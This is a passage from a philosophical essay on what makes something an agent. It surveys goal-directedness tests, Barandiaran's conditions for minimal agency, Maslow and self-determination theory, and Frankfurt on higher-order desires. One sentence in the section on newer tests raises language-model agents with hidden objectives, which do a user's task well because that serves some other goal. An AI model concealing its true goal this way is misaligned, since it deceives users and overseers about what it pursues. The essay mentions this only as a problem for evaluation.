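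Even if the popular version were accurate, it wouldn't show that the wasp lacks agency. Each time the cricket moves, she brings it back, which is the kind of correction that Frankfurt's notion of guidance describes. But she doesn't skip a step that has become unnecessary. This fits what Dung calls habitual control, in which a system responds to a situation with whatever tends to work there, without representing the outcome. In goal-directed control, by contrast, a system represents the outcomes of its actions and how valuable they are. A creature of habit can still be a minimal agent. People also repeat unnecessary steps out of habit. For example, someone who goes back for a forgotten umbrella may well check the front door twice.

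### Agents that fail

Agency without competence is easier to find. Like the three-year-old at the chessboard, a beginner who hits every serve into the net at her first tennis lesson is plainly acting, and she may be trying harder than her instructor.

However, she is incompetent only at serving. Her failed attempts are made up of many small things she does successfully, such as getting to the court, holding the racket by the right end and throwing the ball up roughly where she means to.

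William James described a patient who fails even to move his arm. The patient has lost all feeling in it. He closes his eyes, and the doctor holds the arm down and asks him to raise it. When he opens his eyes, he is astonished to see that it hasn't moved. Jennifer Hornsby and Brian O'Shaughnessy would say that he still did something, because he tried, and trying is a kind of action. Others would say that he attempted an action but didn't perform one. On either view he is still an agent, because agency is a capacity, and people don't lose a capacity just because something prevents them from using it.

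A creature that failed at everything would never even move its limbs as it wanted or keep its mind on anything. Someone who thinks goals are internal states could still insist that it had goals, but it is hard to see what evidence there could be for them. So an agent probably needs to succeed at something, though this is a far lower standard than doing tasks well.

The success may not have to be visible either. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move little except their eyes. Dung counts them as agents, but with diminished agency because they lack efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's requirement that an agent influence its environment was written for artificial systems. Applied to people, it would exclude a patient who could no longer move even their eyes. Such a patient could still count backwards from a hundred or compose a letter in their head. These seem to be things the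 patient does, so influence over the outside world is too strong a requirement for agents in general.

### Ten moves towards the food

If a system can be competent without being an agent, its success alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing a goal. Several researchers have designed formal tests for this. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. An observer can describe it as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, or as an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system mostly picks the actions that best serve that goal. The test then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent from how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

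A simplified example shows how this works. Something on a narrow track makes ten moves, all of them to the left, and there is food at the left end. If it is seeking the food, suppose that it moves towards it with probability 0.9 each time. If it is a random device, it goes left with probability 0.5. The ten moves favour the goal-seeker by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5)^10 = 1.8^10 ≈ 357.

This factor is the likelihood ratio, which the observer still has to combine with how plausible a goal-seeker was beforehand. If most things on tracks are not seeking anything, the observer might start with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 357 gives about 3.6 to 1, so ten moves have raised the probability of a goal-seeker from 1% to about 78%.

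But there are other devices besides random ones. A clockwork toy that always goes left would make these ten moves with probability 1, whereas the goal-seeker would make all ten with a probability of only about 0.35. If the observer thinks beforehand that such a toy is as likely as a goal-seeker, the result changes a great deal:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Probability of ten moves left | Probability afterwards |
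|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the food | 1% | 0.35 | 24% |
| Always goes left | 1% | 1 | 69% |
| Moves at random | 98% | 0.001 | 7% |

Seeing more moves to the left won't raise the probability of a goal-seeker, because a clockwork toy would be more likely to make each of them. To tell the two apart, the observer has to move the food to the right-hand end. If the next three moves are to the right, the clockwork toy is ruled out and the probability of a goal-seeker rises to about 96%. If they are to the left, that probability falls below 0.1%.

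The prior probabilities and the list of hypotheses in this example are both invented. The list is the more serious weakness, because the calculation can compare only the explanations that somebody thought to include. The 78% figure seemed reasonable until the toy was added as a hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues carried out the full comparison with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. They gave agents and devices equal odds at the start. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, the odds strongly favoured a device. They also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, because a rule of turning whenever there is a wall in front predicts the path better than the assumption that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

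In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to get to, so even a clumsy route there is unlikely to be an accident. This supports the ordinary judgement about the tennis beginner, that a poor performance can be strong evidence of a goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build the point into their measure by comparing behaviour with models of a goal-seeker at every level of competence. The score is, roughly, how much better the best-fitting model predicts the behaviour than pure chance does. Suppose a mouse must turn left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random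 scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements depend on the cheese just as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give that mouse a negative score instead.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures do not distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering, and the measure is zero. The objection is a good one, since a man who searches his house for keys he left on the bus is acting and has a goal, although nothing he does in the house could achieve it. The measure could instead assess whether his actions make sense given his beliefs, but the observer would then need to know those beliefs as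 well. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and others to measure a system's capabilities first and then check how far it uses them for the task. That helps with systems that fail through incompetence, but the man may search well and fail only because the keys are not there.

### If its actions had different effects

Moving the food ruled out the toy that always goes left, but it wouldn't rule out a device that simply steps towards the smell of food. To tell that device from a goal-seeker, the experimenter could rewire the track so that a step to the left carries the walker to the right, and give it time to find out. The smell-follower will keep stepping towards the smell and end up further from the food, while a goal-seeker that can learn will start stepping away from the smell to get to the food.

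In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

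Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it heads left, so it should head right. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Heading left now gives it the 0.70 chance. A mouse that learns this and switches is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads. If it keeps heading right however often it slips, it isn't an agent by this test, no matter how well it did on the old ice.

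The definition identifies accidental successes that Orseau and colleagues' method can miss, because their method considers only what a system actually does. Surprisingly, it also implies that a thermostat isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting program if it has stopped learning.

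The two tests therefore disagree about a network in AlphaGo that could play go at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while saying that it wants to win takes one short sentence. That makes it a good candidate for an agent under their test. Kenton and colleagues' test would generally exclude such a network once training is over. Orseau and colleagues' test is probably more useful for predicting the network's next move against an ordinary opponent, and Kenton and colleagues' test is more useful for working out what it would do under new rules.

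Requiring every agent to be able to adapt in this way looks too strong. Suppose a bacterium inherited its entire method of swimming towards food, and would keep using it even if it began to carry the bacterium away from the food. By analogy with the thermostat, the bacterium would not be an agent, but the bacterium together with its evolution would be. Most people who think bacteria are agents would say the opposite. Kenton and colleagues could reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is true, but the bacterium is still what does the swimming. The test is more convincing as a way of identifying agents that act because of what they expect to happen.

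Miehling and colleagues turn the idea into three conditions that come in degrees. A system must produce actions that serve an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that connection changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. A robotic gripper can meet all three, since it can change its grip when a finger becomes less responsive.

Newer tests disturb the system as well as scoring its results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law about intent. To judge whether an AI system has a purpose, they check whether its goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous and when somebody tries to divert it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why good results are not enough. A system with some other objective may do a user's task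 well because being helpful serves that objective too, so an observer could correctly infer that it has a goal but misidentify the goal.

### Choosing a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test can measure agency without some prior choices. It divides the account by Barandiaran and colleagues, discussed in the first section, into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make first, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

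The observer's role is easiest to see in drawing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick could be part of either. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues had already pointed out about their own method. Goals are even harder to pin down, because an observer can find one in anything. An observer could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, or that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

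Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input adapts in the sense that different inputs get different answers, but the rule connecting inputs to answers never changes. This explains much of the disagreement over AlphaGo's network, which responds to every new board position by a fixed rule.

The argument that agency depends on a frame of reference is persuasive, but there could still be a right answer about what counts as an agent once the frame is fixed. Speed works this way. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion.

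Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their examples don't establish this, because some frames are clearly worse than others. An observer who attributes a goal to the broken thermostat learns nothing beyond the fact that it always sets the room to 20 degrees. They acknowledge that usefulness might be a principle for choosing between frames, and leave open which principles are defensible.

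Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a principled way to exclude some of the empty cases. Anything behaves rationally if its goal is equally satisfied whatever happens, so their formal definition counts everything as at least a trivial agent. To be a non-trivial agent, a thing must also behave differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The rock in the pipe and the broken thermostat both fail this test. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that this is all there is to agency.

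Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Much of their case concerns what exactly the goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not accept cheese tomorrow instead. Some of these questions may have no precise answer, but people's goals are vague in the same way. Someone who goes out for "something to eat" has a goal even if they haven't decided between soup and a sandwich. Experimenters can answer other questions by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with a peanut and seeing whether the mouse still runs.

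## Must an agent have goals or drives of its own?

People who insist that an agent must be self-actuating may mean only that it has to start its own movements, or they may mean that its goals must be its own and not somebody else's. Some mean self-actualization, and want an agent to strive to realize its potential. A teenager who mows the lawn because his father told him to is moving himself, but the goal was his father's, and he may feel that his own potential lies elsewhere. He is plainly an agent, so not all of these requirements can be right.

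### Starting one's own movement

In his *Physics*, Aristotle counted all animals among the things that "derive their motion from themselves" (translation on the website Elpenor). He argued that a falling stone doesn't move itself, because if it could start itself moving, it could also stop itself, just as an animal that can walk can also stand still.

Explaining how animals do this was harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), Aristotle called the question of how the soul moves the body "a most difficult problem". In *On the Motion of Animals*, he answers that desire or purpose moves the animal once sensation or imagination has changed something in it. A thirsty animal notices that something is drinkable and drinks. Davidson's later pairing of a desire with a belief is very similar.

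Aristotle also saw that animals need an outside cause to start moving. In a later chapter of the *Physics*, also on Elpenor, he observes that animals sleep while they digest and wake up once the nourishment, which comes from outside, has spread through the body. He insisted on this because he believed that motion had always existed, and if an animal could begin to move with no outside cause, perhaps the whole universe could have done so too.

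A goalkeeper dives because a striker has kicked the ball, but it is still the goalkeeper who dives. If self-movement meant having no outside cause, probably nothing would qualify. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, require only that an agent initiate its actions to some degree, so that outside events influence what it does without determining it. As evidence that living things meet this standard, they cite nerve circuits that spontaneously generate the rhythms of walking and swimming, and brain scans in which task-specific activity amounts to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.

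These findings show that animals are already active when a stimulus arrives. But some movements that start inside an animal, such as hiccups, aren't things the animal does. An account of self-movement therefore also has to explain what kind of inner source makes a movement the animal's own.

### A bacterium swims towards sugar

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the best-known attempt to do this for very simple creatures. It sets three conditions for minimal agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

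A bacterium such as *E. coli* can illustrate all three. It swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. It goes more or less straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so it swims for longer toward sugar than away from it and gradually moves up the gradient. It has no map and, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, can register only one quantity going up or down over time.

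Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Although the bacterium depends on the sugar outside, the sugar is not part of it, because that dependence doesn't run both ways. A pen, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

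Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent has to draw this boundary for itself. If an observer had to draw it, that observer would also be an agent and would need a second observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. This shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries, not that all must. The chain could end with a biologist who needs no observer and who could then draw a boundary around something else.

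Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with its environment. This is hard to define. When iron rusts, as an article in The Philosophers' Magazine remarks, people could equally well say that oxygen and water act on the iron or that the iron acts on them. One idea is that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Another is that the agent is the side whose changes statistically predict changes in the other. This has trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, because the physics is nearly the same except for a split second at the edge.

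Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

dS/dt = f(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = g(S, E; Q)

Δp = h(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical because, at certain times, the agent's own state changes one of the conditions. For example, the diver's leg muscles end the diver's contact with the ground, after which gravity controls the fall, and the bacterium changes how often it tumbles. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what to treat as a state, so the asymmetry depends partly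 on the observer.

Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food can fail to stay alive, because its own organization breaks down without energy. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The bacterium's standard would apply even if no biologist had ever observed it.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply these conditions to particular interactions, so the same person can be an agent in one and not in another. Here are their verdicts on five cases:

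| Interaction | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Human with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

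A tremor, like a hiccup, comes from inside a person but isn't directed at anything the person needs. When a cat moves her kitten somewhere warm, the movement meets the kitten's need but doesn't come from the kitten.

The bacterium's place in the table is open to question. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that its swimming must depend on its metabolism. If a part regulates by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, they treat it as an outside constraint. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards some sugars it can't use, so its swimming seems to depend largely on receptors and not on whether the sugar benefits it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of such reflex-like mechanisms open. Excluding the bacterium for this would be harsh, because a gull that swallows plastic makes a similar mistake and is still trying to feed.

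### Why the robots failed

By these conditions, the robots of 2009 were not agents. A small wheeled robot that avoided the walls of an arena was one object because its parts were bolted together. But its designers decided what counted as the robot and what counted as doing well, often by scoring it on a mathematical function they had fixed in advance. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside. They want the system to benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects whether it can carry on.

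Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes how a system like that could arise from chemistry. A tornado already maintains itself to some extent, because the whirl helps to keep the air whirling. When the weather changes, though, it disappears and can do nothing to prevent this. A protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, can do a little more. Barandiaran's model of one has three reactions:

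A → B + W, B → C + M, C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is the molecule that forms the membrane. One turn of the cycle uses up one A and one F and produces two As, one W and one M, so the reactions can continue as long as food comes in. The cell bursts if food comes in too fast, and the cycle runs down if it comes in too slowly. The membrane therefore has a right and a wrong way to work, although nobody designed it. Barandiaran sees a minimal candidate for action when the membrane adjusts the flow to keep the cell between these limits.

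Some robots have done something similar. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two mechanical tortoises that returned to their hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. A defender of the three conditions could point out that a protocell has more at stake, because it disintegrates when it runs out of food, while a tortoise with a flat battery sits in its hutch until somebody charges it.

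It isn't obvious why an agent must have so much at stake in order to act. Homer's gods can't die, but they still act. They are fictional, but a necessary condition has to hold in every possible case, and an immortal who throws a thunderbolt doesn't seem contradictory. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this, because they allow that the thing under threat could be a habit or a way of life instead of a body. Still, the account is more convincing as an explanation of how goals that nobody assigned came to exist than as proof that only fragile things can have goals.

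### Whether an agent must be alive

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for minimal agency, at least where a living thing has to regulate its interactions, but that a minimal agent doesn't have to be alive. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, tests the second claim on two kinds of system that contain living people but aren't themselves alive: groups, and people who use a device such as a smartphone so closely that person and device work as a single system. Tomczyk argues that both can meet all three conditions. For example, a group's rules can come from its members' dealings with each other rather than from anyone outside.

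The systems theorist John Mingers pointed out that a cell makes its own parts, but a group doesn't make its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the parts of a social system are instead acts of communication, which lead to further ones. Mingers replied that people still have to produce those acts.

Tomczyk concedes that her examples meet the three conditions because of their living parts. The examples therefore show that an agent as a whole needn't be alive, but not that an agent could have no living parts. She doesn't rule out such an agent, and neither do the three conditions.

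Anyone who asks whether something is the source of an activity also has to specify its boundaries. Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk discusses, suggested treating the cat and her kittens as one system. The movement that warms the kitten then comes from inside the system, so the family is an agent, though the kitten by itself still isn't.

### Reasons of one's own

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that agency is the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and that all living organisms can be genuine causes of change. Unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, he and Potter trace these reasons to natural selection. In their view, selection gives organisms the purpose of persisting, and food means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by moving towards it.

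Suppose a laboratory assembled a perfect copy of a bacterium from bottled chemicals. If goals come from what an organism must do to survive, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, the copy would have goals of its own, because it would need sugar as much as any other bacterium. If they come from the history of the organism's ancestors, as Potter and Mitchell hold, it would have none, at least at first. Most people would probably say that the copy was looking for food, which favours the first view. The behaviour of Pacific salmon favours the second. They swim upriver, stop eating, spawn and die, which is difficult to describe as a way of keeping oneself going but easy to explain by natural selection, because the salmon that did it left descendants.

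Some biologists and philosophers think neither account is needed. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Gawne call it "theoretically unsound" to treat the agency of organisms as something beyond mechanisms and adaptation. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that organisms have evolved to achieve things, but that we can't test whether they devise their own goals unless they can report on their mental states. In the same article, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes being an agent from merely behaving like one, and suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for flexible behaviour. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that biological agency involves neither conscious desire nor anything spooky, and that researchers can test for it.

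A goal can belong to a hare even if, as DiFrisco rightly says, the hare didn't devise its interest in staying alive. The essay in Quanta Magazine points out that a hare had no goal of escaping from a fox until the fox appeared. Natural selection supplied the general concern with survival, and the hare combined it with the positions of the fox and the nearest hedge to arrive at what to do. The hare therefore acts on a goal of its own in a fairly modest sense, which doesn't depend on a mysterious life force.

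### Soldiers and employees

An agent can pursue goals that someone else gave it. For example, an officer orders a soldier to hold a bridge until noon. The soldier didn't choose this goal and may think the bridge isn't worth holding, but he still fetches sandbags, moves them when the river rises, and shouts at a driver whose truck is in the way. It would be bizarre to say that only the officer is acting. Most employees also spend their working hours on goals set by others. If agents could pursue only goals they had thought of themselves, few soldiers or employees would count as agents at work.

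So a goal doesn't have to originate with the agent. Very few goals do, if traced back far enough. Evolution gave people hunger, parents and advertisers influence what a toddler wants to eat, and someone who takes up the cello purely for herself was presumably influenced by hearing one. The origin of a goal can matter for other reasons. For example, if holding the bridge was a crime, the officer who ordered it deserves some of the blame.

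The soldier has made the goal of holding the bridge his own, at least in the sense that it guides what he does without further orders, which is why he moves the sandbags when the river rises. Another soldier might put down each sandbag only when a sergeant tells him to, and stop when the sergeant looks away. His goal is to stay out of trouble rather than to hold the bridge, but having that goal still makes him an agent.

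Barandiaran and colleagues can accept all this. They allow that some norms, such as social ones, begin partly outside the individual, who then internalizes them, acts on them, and is affected in some way by succeeding or failing. They object only to systems whose norms all stay external. In a more demanding sense, a goal is an agent's own only if the agent endorses it, which is part of the question of whether agents must reflect on themselves.

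The last question is whether the agent can revise the goal. The soldier could decide that the order is pointless and leave, though he might be punished for it, whereas a bacterium can't decide to give up sugar. Potter and Mitchell similarly distinguish doing what one wants, which they associate with agency, from being able to "want what you want", which they reserve for free will. But even people can't revise all their goals. A man can't decide to stop wanting air, and most parents couldn't stop caring whether their children were alive, yet people are no less agents when they come up for breath or pull a child out of a pond.

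An agent therefore needs a goal that guides its behaviour from within, whoever supplied the goal and whether or not it could be different. This is close to what Frankfurt meant by guidance. It leaves the thermostat as a borderline case, because the set point controls what the thermostat does, even though somebody else chose it. Excluding the thermostat requires a further condition, such as having something at stake. The common claim that AI systems have only programmed goals is about where the goals came from, so it can't by itself settle whether those systems are agents.

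### Realizing one's potential

The idea of self-actualization entered psychology through Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated German soldiers with brain injuries during and after the First World War. Many kept their belongings in rigid order and avoided any situation they might not be able to manage. A task beyond their ability could distress them so much that they failed at things they could normally do. Goldstein concluded that merely preserving oneself is characteristic of sickness. In *The Organism* (1934), he argued that organisms have a single basic drive, to realize their capacities as fully as they can, and that hunger and sex are forms of it.

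The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers had a similar view. He liked to describe the potatoes that his family stored in the basement when he was a boy. In the dark they put out pale sprouts two or three feet long, which grew towards a small window. They would never become healthy plants, but Rogers thought they were striving to. He called this striving the actualizing tendency and believed every living organism had it. He kept the term "self-actualization" for the part that concerns a person's idea of who they are.

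The American psychologist Abraham Maslow borrowed the term "self-actualization" from Goldstein but narrowed it. In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), he arranged human needs in a rough order: food and other bodily needs, safety, love, esteem, and self-actualization. When people have largely satisfied one need, the next starts to dominate. A person who has satisfied the first four will still be restless unless they are doing what they are fitted for. "What a man can be, he must be," Maslow wrote. He guessed that the average citizen had satisfied 85% of their bodily needs but only 10% of their need for self-actualization. When he later screened three thousand college students for self-actualizing people, he found only one he could use immediately.

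The evidence for Maslow's order of needs is weak. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in 1976 and found only partial support in thirteen studies. Ten used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together, to check whether needs fall into Maslow's groups, and three asked people to rank their needs. Studies that followed people over time did not support the claim that satisfying one need activates the next. Wahba and Bridwell thought the theory was so hard to define precisely that it was almost untestable.

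Louis Tay and Ed Diener had far more data in 2011, from about 60,000 people in 123 countries. They asked whether people had enough food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, felt respected, were learning things, and could choose how to spend their time. People who had more of these tended to be better off in some way almost everywhere, which supports the idea that some needs are universal. People also tended to meet their basic needs first. But having friends and respect was good for people even if they were short of food or safety, so they didn't have to meet their needs in Maslow's order to benefit.

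Who is right about the order hardly matters for the question of agency. In Maslow's theory, a starving man may steal a loaf out of hunger alone, and self-actualization plays no part until he has eaten. Maslow never suggested that the man isn't acting. Goldstein and Rogers attribute the drive to all organisms, but only by defining it so broadly that a potato has it. An agent that isn't alive could lack the drive, and neither of them argued that such an agent is impossible. Self-actualization is therefore either a drive that many agents lack or one that every living thing has, and it doesn't help to identify agents in either case.

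### Puzzles for a dollar

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is a more careful descendant of this tradition. It began with a 1971 experiment in which Deci had 24 students work on Soma, a set of seven oddly shaped blocks that fit together to make a cube and many other figures. Each student came for three sessions. In the second, half of them earned a dollar for every figure they completed in time, while the others were never paid. During each session the experimenter told the student to do whatever they liked and left the room for eight minutes. The student had magazines to read, and an observer behind a one-way window timed how long they kept working on the puzzle.

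The paid students spent 248 seconds of this free time on the puzzle in the first session, 314 in the second, when they could earn money, and 199 in the third, after the payments stopped. The unpaid students spent 214, 206 and 242 seconds. Deci took this as a sign that payment had reduced the students' interest in the puzzle itself. With only twelve students in each group, the result was on the edge of statistical significance. In a further experiment he praised students instead of paying them, and their interest held up better than that of students he did not praise.

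By 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan could combine 128 experiments in a meta-analysis. They measured effects in *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. These were the effects on what people did in their free time:

| Reward | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 |
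| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unrewarded person will spend longer on the task than a randomly chosen rewarded one about 61% of the time. Rewards had even smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was, at −0.15 when the reward was for taking part and −0.17 when it was for completing the task.

The meta-analysis was part of an argument with Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who in 1994 had combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did little harm overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and people can't lose interest in a task that never interested them. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two and found that rewards increased the time people spent on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, the harm came mainly from material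 rewards that people expected and that had little to do with how well they performed. Both sides therefore found that paying people just for doing something they already enjoy can reduce their interest in it, but they still disagreed about how worried schools and employers should be.

Deci and Ryan also argued that people have three basic psychological needs: competence, relatedness to others, and autonomy. In their sense, people are autonomous when they willingly endorse what they are doing, even if it was someone else's idea, so autonomy is different from independence. The teenager might mow the lawn because he will otherwise lose his phone, because he would feel guilty if he didn't, or because he thinks everyone in the house should do their share. He depends on his father equally in all three cases, but he is more autonomous in each than in the one before. A brother who refuses to mow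 just to annoy their father is independent but not especially autonomous, since his father still determines what he does. In 2003 Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues studied 559 people in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States, and found that those who endorsed their cultural practices more fully tended to report greater well-being, whether the practices were collectivist or individualist.

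None of this makes autonomy a condition of agency. Deci and Ryan describe the three needs as things people require to grow and be well. In their theory, people who act under pressure are still motivated, and only people who have no intention of acting lack motivation. Someone could still propose autonomy as the mark of a better or fuller kind of agency, but it would come in degrees and vary from day to day. A student who solves the block puzzle only for the dollar is less self-determined than one who does it for fun, but both solve it on purpose.

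## Must an agent reflect on itself?

A student who solves puzzles only for the dollar may wish that money motivated him less, while another may never have thought about it. Both solve the puzzles on purpose, but only the first has an opinion about his motive. Harry Frankfurt based a theory of persons on this difference. David Velleman later argued that the standard theory of action, which does not include such opinions, leaves out the agent.

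### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette or go for a walk, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire. For example, a smoker may want not to want cigarettes, and a man bored by opera may want to want to go.

People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to feel the craving but not to take the drug, which he might lock away first. Another man wants to get on with his work, and he wants that desire to move him rather than his desire to chat. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act their "will", and a desire about what one's will should be a second-order volition. The man at work has a second-order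 volition, but the doctor doesn't. In Frankfurt's view, only beings with second-order volitions are persons.

Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt thinks this addict can sensibly complain that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

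The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent with no second-order volitions. He too may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt's wanton never asks whether he wants his desires to move him. He can still reason well, put things off and deliberate about how to get what he wants, even though the word "wanton" suggests someone who grabs whatever is in front of him. A wanton addict might compare dealers' prices, save up for a month, and tell his sister a convincing story about where the money went.

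Frankfurt defines wantons as agents, and he says that all very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons. He allows that adults sometimes act wantonly too. His theory therefore can't support the claim that every agent reflects on itself. He also denies that a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions is a person, though he admits that this is "somewhat arbitrary".

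His account of free will uses the same ideas. People have freedom of action if they can do what they want, and freedom of the will if they can have the will they want. A dog off its lead can run wherever it likes, but it has no view about what its will should be, so the freedom of its will can't be a problem for it. The unwilling addict does have such a view, and he feels his lack of free will because he can't have the will he wants.

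Frankfurt then adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Frankfurt still says that the addict takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because the craving that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by.

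### Why the higher desire should count

Suppose a man wants a second slice of cake and wants that desire not to move him. He also finds his fussing about cake tiresome and wants to be rid of it. It isn't obvious which of these attitudes is really his. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues against Frankfurt that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person could be as indifferent to their second-order volitions as a wanton is to his cravings. Adding a third-order or higher desire would raise the same problem.

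Frankfurt had anticipated this problem. He wrote that a person can identify "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson found this arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to consider still higher orders. If commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, higher-order desires are unnecessary, because people can, and usually do, commit themselves directly to a course of action. A woman deciding whether to take a job in another city normally thinks about the job, the rent and her mother's health, rather than surveying her desires and picking one to support.

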